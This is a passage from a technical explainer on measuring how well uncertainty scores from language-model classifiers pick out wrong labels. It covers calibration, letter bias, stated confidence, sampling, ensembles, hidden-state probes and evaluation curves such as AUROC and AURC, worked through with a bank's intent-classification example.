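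Scoring only at branching points removes the "Finance" effect. Suppose the bank's model gives "card" a probability of 0.6, then "_arrived" 0.5 and "_in" 0.3, and finally "_transit" 0.99 after "_in". *card_arrived* is more probable at the one point where the two labels diverge, but length normalization over all tokens ranks *card_in_transit* higher, at 0.56 to 0.55. Leaving out the forced "_transit" lowers the score of *card_in_transit* to 0.42, while *card_arrived* stays at 0.55. Skipping forced tokens also saves computation. Cook and Song cut the number of decoding steps by 96% on Banking77 with Gemma 4's tokens, although the time saved is not exactly proportional.

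Renormalizing the branches makes little difference in the film example because nearly all the probability is on permitted tokens. It matters more when a label starts like ordinary prose. If, after "very", the model assigned a probability of 0.45 to "positive", 0.04 to "negative" and the rest to words such as "moving", the total likelihood of *very positive* would halve to 0.135 without renormalization. Renormalizing would keep it at 0.29, because "positive" would still have 92% of the probability on permitted tokens.

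All these rules assume that the model is about to write a label. Some models instead start with "Answer:", a bullet point or formatting marks, which leaves very little probability for the label tokens. One remedy is to write the start of the answer for the model, up to the point where the label belongs. Dhar and colleagues also found that in vLLM, a popular program for running models, the setting for permitted tokens restricted the text the model wrote but not the probabilities vLLM returned, so they had to change two lines of the program's code.

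### Label codes and letter bias

One-token codes avoid all of this and need only a single step, even for 77 labels. But they reduce the accuracy of Cook and Song's models by 3 to 6 points on average. They also introduce a new bias, because a model may assign some letters higher probability whatever they stand for.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how often models chose each answer letter on 1,000 exam questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. One 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full exam set, its accuracy was 53.1% with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D.

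The bias could come from the letter itself or from the option's place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and in another test removed them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling barely reduced the bias and removing the letters nearly eliminated it, which suggests that the letters caused it. Some other models were still biased toward certain places in the list. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat the options fairly didn't help. These models are from 2023, so the size of the bias needs to be measured again for current models.

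The direct fix is to rotate the labels among the letters. With three labels, this means running the prompt three times, moving each label along one letter each time, and averaging each label's probability over the three runs. Every label then appears once with every letter. But this takes one call per label for each message, which is 77 calls for Banking77.

Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe, rotates the labels only for a small sample, such as 5% of the messages. For each message in the sample, it averages the log-probability of each letter over the rotations:

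prior(letter) ∝ exp(average of ln P(letter) over the rotations)

Each letter is paired with every label once, so the labels' content affects every letter's average equally and cancels out, leaving only the model's preference for the letter. PriDe averages these preferences over the sample to get a prior, then runs the model once on each remaining message, divides the letter probabilities by the prior and rescales them.

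For the top-up message, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to A (*reverted top-up*), 0.30 to B (*failed top-up*) and 0.10 to C (*pending top-up*). If the letter priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dividing by them gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. The predicted label is still *reverted top-up*, but its margin over the runner-up drops from 0.30 to 0.07. So letter bias can distort an uncertainty score even when it doesn't change the label. The predictions that PriDe did change were usually ones the model had made with low confidence.

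PriDe assumes that the letter preference is much the same for every message. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes an alternative, CalibraEval, which learns a function that maps observed letter probabilities to unbiased ones.

### Removing a preference for some labels

Full label names have a similar problem. A model may favour "good" over "atrocious" because "good" is the more common word, or favour a label that appeared often in the prompt's examples. The correction again divides by an estimate of this preference, which researchers usually obtain in one of two ways.

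**Contextual calibration** replaces the message with text that contains no information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask placeholder and "Lorem ipsum", and average the label probabilities over the five inputs. Any preference for a label must then come from the prompt and the labels. This takes five calls, regardless of the number of messages to classify.

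**Batch calibration** uses the real messages instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes the method as averaging each label's log-probability over a batch of unlabelled messages, then subtracting that average from that label's log-probability for each message. It needs no extra model calls.

Batch calibration makes the same correction whether the model is biased toward a label or the label really is common. Suppose 95% of messages are not complaints, and the model's average probabilities correctly reflect this. A new message gets 0.90 for *not a complaint* and 0.10 for *complaint*. Dividing by the averages, 0.95 and 0.05, gives 0.95 and 2.0. These normalize to 0.32 and 0.68, so the message is labeled a complaint with a confidence of 0.68.

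*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) softens the correction by raising the average to a power α between 0 and 1 before dividing. With its α of 0.75, the two labels in this example would come out about equal, still far from 0.90 and 0.10. The report acknowledges that the correction lowers accuracy when one label dominates. Choosing α required labelled data, but the rest of the method needs none.

Contextual calibration overcompensates for label length when applied to total likelihoods. Short labels have high likelihoods on empty inputs, so dividing by those likelihoods lowers their scores too much, and the model picks long labels almost regardless of the message. On Banking77, with five examples in the prompt, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false labels, averaged here over the 77 intents) from 37.8 to 0.1 out of 100. Normalizing for length before dividing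 raised the score to 59.5.

The same correction made results worse on a four-topic news task, where the five examples already showed the model every label. Dhar and colleagues warn that correction can also reduce confidence in the right answer when the user picks examples that resemble the new message, because the apparent bias is then partly real evidence about the message's label. The safest approach is to try any correction on a few hundred checked messages first.

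### Asking the model how sure it is

When a service returns only text, the simplest option is to ask the model for a confidence along with the label. In Cook and Song's version, the model returns a label and a percentage in a fixed format. They tried both orders. When the percentage comes first, the model rates an answer it has not yet written.

The alternative is a verbal scale. Cook and Song offer five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", and convert them to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) used five words, from "no" to "absolute", and converted them to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The middle step means 60% in the first study and 50% in the second. Such differences in conversion change ECE but not AUROC. Both kinds of stated confidence tend to produce only a few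 distinct values.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so the number may not match the label probabilities. A model could give *reverted top-up* a probability of 0.60 and still write "95%". Some replies contain no readable number, and Cook and Song count those as 100% confident. Another default would change the scores, which matters when comparing results.

**P(True)** combines asking with token probabilities. After the model has chosen a label, a second prompt shows it the original instructions, the message and the label, and asks whether the label is correct, "True" or "False". The score is

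P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")),

using the next-token probabilities. If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" 0.18, the score is 0.80. Cook and Song's prompt presents the label as an annotator's answer, so the same prompt could equally check labels from a person or another model.

P(True) needs the probabilities of only two tokens, and a service that returns the 20 most likely tokens will usually include both. It works for labels of any length, and the label itself can come from ordinary text output. But it scores only one label at a time, so the user would have to ask about every label in turn to get a runner-up, margin or entropy.

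### Running the same prompt several times

The methods in this group run the classification repeatedly, changing something each time, and measure how much the label varies. This variation means different things depending on what they change.

**Repeated sampling** gives the model the same prompt several times, so the answers differ only by chance. The model draws each token at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how random the draws are. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) draw five answers at a temperature of 0.7, take the most common one, and compute the entropy of the answer shares. Five matching answers give 0, a 4–1 split gives 0.50 and a 3–2 split gives 0.67. With five samples, the entropy can take only seven values. Arana and colleagues tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions,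 and the procedure can be applied directly to labels.

When a model answers with a one-token code, sampling is a slow way to estimate probabilities the model has already computed, and it distorts them if the temperature isn't 1. Cook and Song draw ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The top-up message's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If a message has 0.90 on one label and 0.10 on another, all ten samples will give the same label about 88% of the time, so the message will usually look as certain as one with 0.99 on a single label.

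Sampling adds more information for a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That reasoning may have nearly determined the label before the model outputs it, and the label's token probability measures certainty given that chain. Additional samples show whether other chains lead to the same label.

**Rewording the message** tests whether the label depends on how the message is phrased. In *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrased each user's question about 15 times. For example, "Who are the suppliers that I need to pay?" became "Which suppliers am I in debt to currently?" Another model then chose a data source to answer each version, and the confidence was the share of versions that led to the most common choice. If 8 of 15 versions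 lead to source A, 4 to B and 3 to C, the prediction is A with a confidence of 8/15, or 53%.

Rajamohan and colleagues argue that sampling measures a model's uncertainty about one phrasing of a message, while rewording the message measures its uncertainty about the intent behind it. A model might choose the same label in every sample because one word triggers it, and rewording can expose that. But rewording can also change the meaning, especially in Banking77, where a small change can turn a failed top-up into a reverted one. The model would then be right to change its label.

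To interpret a new vote share, the method compares it with the shares for earlier right and wrong predictions. It got 92.7% of 179 test questions right and 13 wrong, so the reported 7.7% of wrong predictions with a share above 70% is a single question.

The user can also vary the **rest of the prompt**, such as the instructions or the order of the labels or examples, to measure how much the prediction depends on the prompt writer's arbitrary choices. Dhar and colleagues test a method that averages the label probabilities over five random orders of the examples, which takes five model calls.

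Averaging probabilities across example orders can hide where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose two orders give *failed top-up* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. But with 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is confident under each order and changes with the order, which a better prompt might fix. With 0.5 both times, the model can't separate the labels under either order. Keeping the individual results as well as the average preserves this difference.

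### Disagreement among models

Different models have different training, so comparing them can reveal errors that one model makes consistently. The simplest score is the share of models that choose the same label, which requires only text. Farr and colleagues also take into account how sure each model is. They first compute a margin for each model from the logarithms of its two highest label probabilities:

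C = ln p₁ − ln p₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

This differs from the margin p₁ − p₂ used earlier. It depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so rescaling the label probabilities leaves it unchanged. The ensemble score for a label is the sum of C over the models that chose it. Suppose three models classify the top-up message:

| Model | Top label | p₁ | p₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reverted top-up | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
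| 2 | reverted top-up | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| 3 | failed top-up | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

*Reverted top-up* scores 0.69 + 2.08 = 2.77. Model 3 doesn't affect that score. Farr and colleagues chose this design to reward agreement without penalizing disagreement, which they consider especially important when there are many labels.

The rule can rank a weak unanimous vote below a split one. If all three models had chosen *reverted top-up* with margins of 0.69, the total would be 2.08, which is lower than the total for this split vote. The score also has no upper limit, so a model that regularly gives its top label a probability of 0.999 and the runner-up 0.0005 adds 7.6 each time and outweighs the others. Converting each model's margins to ranks before adding them would prevent this.

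Farr and colleagues combined Llama 3.1 8B, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4o in an ensemble on three social-science tasks. On average, the ensemble score was best at identifying errors, but in detecting political ideology it did worse than the single-model margin for two of the three models.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of messages and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.8% of messages. If they are all wrong on the same messages, that rises to 20%, and the second and third models add no information. Real models are likely somewhere in between, because they are trained on similar text and interpret label names in similar ways. On the hate-speech dataset, for example, any model that took "Incitement to Violence" literally would make the same mistakes as Jev. Rewording and repeated sampling have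 the same weakness, since every vote comes from the same model.

### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. These numbers may contain signs of a likely error that don't show up in the output. A linear probe is a small separate model that looks for such signs. It takes the hidden state **h** at the last token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a probability:

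P(label is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + b)))

Training requires messages for which someone has checked the model's label. For each one, the user saves the hidden state and records 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong, then fits the weights to predict that value. The language model's own weights don't change. The user repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer that predicts best on held-out messages. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found that middle layers usually gave the best results.

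Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden state anyway. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built probes for models that decide which of two responses is better, a classification task with two labels. Their probes needed about a tenth of the computation of methods that draw ten samples. They trained the probes to minimize the Brier score and prompted the judge model to state its uncertainty in words before its verdict, so that the hidden state could also reflect any hedging.

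The main obstacle to using probes is the need for labelled data from the right task. Cohen and colleagues trained probes on 16 datasets, mostly question answering, with some mathematics and programming. A probe that worked on its own dataset often did little better than chance on another, although probes for different mathematics datasets transferred fairly well. Radharapu and colleagues got better transfer with probes for language-model judges, which they trained on two datasets of about 10,200 and 12,700 examples. These probes were well calibrated on one unfamiliar benchmark but underconfident on an easier one.

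A bank would probably have far fewer. If it checks 1,000 labels from a model that is 80% accurate, it gets about 200 errors to learn from, while a probe on the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has a weight for each of 4,096 numbers. The probe can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so it needs a penalty on large weights and should be tested on messages it wasn't trained on.

The effort spent checking labels could also go towards fine-tuning a classifier such as BERT. But fine-tuning requires the correct intent for every message, while training a probe only requires marking each label right or wrong, which is quicker than choosing among 77 intents.

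## Testing whether a score picks out the errors

A bank can find out which of these scores works on its own messages by checking a sample of labels by hand. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the messages that the classifier handles now.
2. Have staff choose the right intent for each one without seeing the model's answer.
3. Run the classifier and record its label and uncertainty score.
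4. Sort the messages from most to least uncertain and see where the wrong labels fall.

If the errors fall evenly along the whole ranking, the bank might as well check messages at random.

The sample has to resemble the data in use, because a score that works on one kind of text may do worse on another. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes to detect wrong answers to maths problems. For all three models they tried, probes trained on one problem set ranked errors less well on the other. (The models' numerical precision and output limit changed too, so the problems may not be the only cause.)

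When errors are rare, checking a larger share of the uncertain messages finds more of them, but the sample's raw error rate then overstates the overall rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled risky translations from Pali. Major errors made up 28.0% of the 500 riskiest items and 6.9% of all 3,000 in the sample, and neither figure estimates the rate in the full corpus. Weighting each checked item by the number of items it represents corrects for the oversampling. If the bank checks half of its uncertain messages and a tenth of the rest, each checked uncertain message counts twice and each of the other checked messages counts ten times.

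### One ranking, three curves

The ten checked labels that illustrated AUROC earlier are enough to show the arithmetic. Three of them were wrong, with confidences of 0.87, 0.68 and 0.44. Suppose staff set labels aside for review, starting with the least confident:

| Set aside | Kept | Accuracy of kept labels | Error rate of kept labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |
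| 1 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |

The half error comes from a tie between two labels with a confidence of 0.68, one right and one wrong. Anyone who sets aside exactly three labels has to pick between them at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates image classifiers, averages over that choice so that the order of the data file doesn't affect the result.

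Each of the last three columns gives a curve:

- The **accuracy–rejection curve** plots the accuracy of the kept labels against the share set aside.
- The **risk–coverage curve** plots their error rate, or selective risk, against the share kept (the coverage). It is the first curve turned upside down and read from the other end.
- The **error-capture curve** plots the share of all errors found against the share reviewed.

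Setting aside more labels doesn't always improve accuracy on the remaining labels. Accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.75 when six labels are set aside instead of four, because the two extra labels were correct and the error with a confidence of 0.87 remains.

Error capture is the most direct measure for a team with a fixed amount of time. Reviewing 40% of this list finds 67% of the errors, and a random 40% would find 40% on average. The other curves contain the same information at any given point, as Gulati and Wunder show with a simple identity:

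error rate of unreviewed labels = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors found) ÷ (1 − share reviewed)

At 40% review, this is 0.30 × 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.17, as in the table. A paper that reports both numbers for the same budget is therefore repeating the same result.

### Summarizing a curve in one number

The usual summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate over every number of labels kept, from one to ten:

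AURC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.22 + 0.30) ÷ 10 = 0.16

A lower AURC is better. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve, computed at the same points, is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Small choices in the code change these values. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that its way of normalizing the area gives slightly larger AURCs than the alternative, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

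The **prediction rejection ratio (PRR)** compares the score with the worst and best that one could reasonably expect. It is the main measure that Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use for whole answers:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) ÷ (area for a perfect ranking − area for random rejection)

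Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.70 on average, so its area is 0.70. A perfect ranking rejects the three errors first and has an area of 0.9353. The score's area is 0.8397, so its PRR is (0.8397 − 0.70) ÷ (0.9353 − 0.70) = 0.59, which means it achieves 59% of the possible gain over random rejection.

AUROC summarizes the error-capture curve. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of errors found, averaged over all review budgets from 0 to 100%, equals half the error rate plus accuracy times AUROC. For the ten labels, this average is 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.738 = 0.67.

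AUROC can hide differences that matter to a small team because it gives a review budget of 80% the same weight as one of 5%. In one comparison on school maths problems, Gulati and Wunder could not establish a difference in AUROC between a probe and the probability from the model's own yes-or-no verdict. But with 5% of answers reviewed, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

### Which summaries depend on accuracy

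To see how accuracy affects each number, take classifier B from earlier, which put 71% of its right labels and 15% of its wrong ones in the confident group. Keep those shares fixed and change only how many labels are right:

| Accuracy | AUROC | PRR | Errors found at 20% review | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 33% | 0.211 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 42.5% | 0.085 |
| 98% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 57% | 0.007 |

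Only AUROC stays the same when the error rate falls, though PRR changes little. Computing the same ratio from the error-capture curve would remove that small change, because the result always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. AURC falls by a factor of 30, although the score is no better at separating right labels from wrong ones. The share of errors found rises because checking a fixed number of labels can catch a larger share of the errors when there are fewer of them.

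Two scores attached to the same predicted labels have equal accuracy, so the choice between risk–coverage and ROC curves matters less. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one score's risk–coverage curve is at least as good as another's everywhere if and only if its ROC curve is too. When the curves cross, AUROC and the area under the risk–coverage curve can still rank the two scores differently.

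AURC has a further flaw, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces to the way it averages error rates. An error among the most confident labels counts even when only a few labels are kept, and a single mistake is then a large share of them. In a list of 1,000 labels, an error on the most confident label adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the list. AURC can therefore improve while accuracy and AUROC both get worse.

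Their replacement divides the number of errors kept by all labels instead of the kept ones. The area under that curve, AUGRC, needs only accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten labels, the AUGRC is 0.10, meaning that 10% of the items, averaged over all coverage levels, have wrong labels that were accepted. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six image datasets.

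### Scores with only a few values

One tied pair of scores is harmless, but stated confidence produces hundreds of ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*) asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

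A user can then set only a few distinct thresholds. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% meant moving to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. This example looks worse partly by chance, because the test set has 872 reviews and one fewer error among those kept would have met the target at the first threshold. The gap between thresholds would remain, though. Merdjanovska and colleagues found similar clustering with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, and on three more datasets covering sentiment, question topics and product relevance. Using a scale from 0 to 9 made the clustering worse.

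The gaps also create a problem for evaluation, because software has to fill in the curve between thresholds. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold that a user could set. By convention, accuracy is 100% once everything has been rejected.

Classifier A shows how much this can matter. It gave every label a confidence of 0.8, so its curve has only two points, 80% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. A straight line between them has an area of 0.90, as if rejecting half of the messages would raise accuracy to 90%. The stepwise area is 0.80, which is right for a score that can't find any errors.

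Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on the four datasets with both kinds of interpolation, then added one of their own:

| Method (Qwen3-32B) | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3× |
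| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8× |
| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0× |
| Stated digits weighted by probability | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1.7× |

Repeated sampling fell from first place to last when stepwise interpolation replaced linear interpolation. Four answers allow only a few different vote shares, so most of its linear area came from straight lines drawn between distant points. Its AUROC was also the lowest of the six, which supports the stepwise result. With Claude, it fell from first to last out of four. Several earlier papers used linear interpolation, often because the standard function in scikit-learn, a popular software library, works that way.

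Stepwise interpolation is correct for someone who has to set a threshold, but too strict for a team with a fixed number of checks. That team can review a random part of a tied group, and so reach points between the thresholds. The straight line up to 100% is wrong for both the threshold setter and the team. For classifier B, the area is 0.89 with steps, 0.915 with random choice among ties and 0.935 with straight lines.

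The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose, the last row of the table, uses the probabilities behind the digits that the model writes:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for a 9 and 0.3 for an 8 in the tens place, then 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 0 in the units place. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units 4, so the confidence is 91%. The formula assumes the two digits are independent. They aren't, but the tens digit largely determines the result. The formula requires token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

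On SST-2 this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the datasets, the stepwise area was 2.3 points higher than with plain stated confidence, with no extra computation. It was only 0.002 higher than with averaging four stated confidences, so the advantage over that method is that it needs less computation. AUROC rose by only 0.009 and calibration hardly changed, so the remedy gives the user more thresholds to choose from without making the model much better at recognizing its errors.

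### How many errors the sample needs

An AUROC from a small sample can be far off. A standard formula, due to Hanley and McNeil, estimates its variance from the AUROC itself (A) and the numbers of wrong labels (w) and right labels (r):

variance = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (w × r)

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The 95% confidence interval is A plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Medical researchers use the formula to plan studies. For *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, it gave an interval of 0.66 to 0.84 for an expected AUROC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other.

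For a classifier with an AUROC of 0.80, close to Jev's average, the intervals are:

| Labels checked | Wrong labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.76–0.84 |

The first two rows are the same because precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which is nearly always the errors. Checking ten times as many labels adds almost no precision if the extra labels are all correct. For the list of ten labels with three errors, the interval starts at 0.36, so the score could be worse than chance.

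The formula assumes that the scores follow a particular distribution. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared it on forty datasets with a method that uses the actual scores, and the two agreed closely. The largest differences were in the datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases, which give both methods little data.

If a sample contains *n* errors and the bank finds a share *p* of them at a fixed budget, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* rearranges this formula to find the sample size. If the bank expects to find half of the errors and wants to know the share to within 10 points, it needs about 96 errors. To get that many, it would have to check about 480 messages if the model is 80% accurate and about 4,800 if it is 98% accurate.

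### Mistakes that spoil the test

**Tuning and testing on the same sample.** Suppose a bank tries eight scores on 100 messages with 20 errors and keeps the best. Even if all eight were useless and unrelated to each other, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.60 by luck. The same problem arises when choosing a prompt, a threshold or a layer for a probe. The bank needs one sample for making these choices and a separate one for the final test. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the difference between the error rate a threshold was tuned to achieve and the error rate on separate test data, averaged over a range of target rates.

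**Wrong reference labels.** If a member of staff picks the wrong intent, a correct and confident prediction counts as a confident error. This lowers AUROC most when the model is accurate. The version of B with 98% accuracy makes 20 errors in 1,000 messages. If staff mistakes make another 20 correct predictions look like errors, its AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), which covers classifiers for maintenance, safety and recall reports, an audit attributed only a minority of the disagreements between model and recorded label to the model. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of two image classifiers and found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A second person should therefore recheck the most confident errors first. They should also recheck some cases where the model and the reference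 agree, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it.

Cook and Song treat a missing confidence as 100% and count a reply without a readable label as wrong, so a garbled reply can be scored as an error made with complete certainty. This hardly affected their larger models, since 0.01% of Gemma 4 31B's replies were unreadable, but smaller models generally produced more of them.

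Suppose B had returned 20 unreadable replies on top of its 1,000 labels. Counting them as certain would lower its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71, while giving them a confidence of zero would raise it to 0.80. Both numbers are artifacts, because a missing label is obvious without an uncertainty score. It is better to report these replies separately and review all of them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) puts unparsable outputs at the front of the queue for checking logic annotations.

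### Scoring by the cost of errors and abstentions

The curves so far treat all errors as equally bad and ignore the cost of a review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares two review orders that had nearly equal exposure to wrong answers at a 20% budget. One of them left less harm because it caught different errors.

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue that the evaluation should start from these penalties. Suppose an accepted wrong label carries a penalty of 1, an accepted right label 0, and an abstention γ. If confidences are true probabilities, abstaining whenever one minus the confidence exceeds γ gives the lowest average penalty. The average penalty under that policy then measures the quality of the labels and the score together.

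Suppose a manual check costs the bank 15% as much as an uncorrected mistake, so γ = 0.15. B's confident labels have an uncertainty of 0.05 and the others 0.425, so the system keeps the first group, with its 30 errors, and abstains on the other 400 messages. The cost is (30 + 400 × 0.15) ÷ 1,000 = 0.09 per message. With A, every label has an uncertainty of 0.20, so the system abstains on every message, at a cost of 0.15 per message. With C, the overconfident copy of B, no label has an uncertainty above 0.10, so the system accepts them all, and the 200 errors cost 0.20 per message.

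People choosing a model often don't know γ, the penalty for abstaining. The ECUAS metrics therefore average the overall penalty over all possible values of γ, weighted in proportion to γⁿ⁻¹. Setting *n* to 1 treats all values of γ as equally likely, and setting it to 0 gives more weight to cases where abstaining is penalized much less than an error. A very large *n* puts so much weight on high values of γ that the metric approaches the plain error rate.

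With many labels, the formulas become simple. For *n* = 1, the metric is the error rate plus the top-label Brier score. For *n* = 0, each label costs its uncertainty *u*, and each wrong label costs a further −ln *u*:

| Classifier | Error rate | AUROC | ECUAS, n = 1 | ECUAS, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

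Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. This setting penalizes confident errors without limit, so a single wrong label with confidence exactly 1 makes the average penalty infinite. Anyone who uses it has to deal with unparsable answers first.

In their experiments, the metric revealed problems that other metrics missed. When GPT-2, an early language model, classified news articles by topic, its confidences were so poor that its cost at *n* = 0 was 1.005 times that of a system that always returns the overall topic frequencies. Recalibration reduced this to 0.71. The uncalibrated model's usual log-probability score was 0.81 on the same scale, which suggests that the model was clearly better than that baseline. They also warn against comparing AUROC between systems that give different answers, because each system then has a different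 set of errors to detect.

The user has to specify more than AUROC requires: the loss from each kind of error, either γ or a value of *n*, and the number of labels. The uncertainty score must also be an estimate of the expected loss. When all errors are equally bad, this is one minus the probability that the label is right. A margin or a sum of votes has to be converted into such an estimate first.

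The metric gives the wrong ranking for finding errors by hand. In the table, it places C below A, as the Brier score did, although C is much better for this purpose. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit users who set their threshold by experiment and don't need to read the scores as probabilities. A bank that makes a fixed number of checks per day is such a user and should compare the shares of errors found with that many checks. ECUAS is the better test if an automated system will accept or reject labels according to their stated probabilities.

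## Which scores pick out errors best

Cook and Song ran the fullest comparison on classification, testing most of the single-model scores on the same eleven open-weight models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five datasets had 3 to 151 labels and covered fact-checking, film reviews, newsgroup topics, banking requests (Banking77) and a broader set of customer requests (CLINC150). Each method used one prompt per dataset, with no worked examples, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

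The averages below leave out the two Llama 3.2 models, which were much less accurate than the other nine. JSON is a structured text format that programs can read easily.

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full label names, total likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Branching points only, length-normalized | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| One-token codes | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
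| One-token codes, in JSON | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated percentage, before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.77, while scores that need only the model's text had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Averaged over all review budgets, checking the most uncertain answers first would find about 69% of the errors if uncertainty came from the probabilities of full label names, 61% if it came from a percentage the model states after the label, and 55% if it came from ten sampled answers. Checking at random would find 50%, and a perfect ranking would find 86%.

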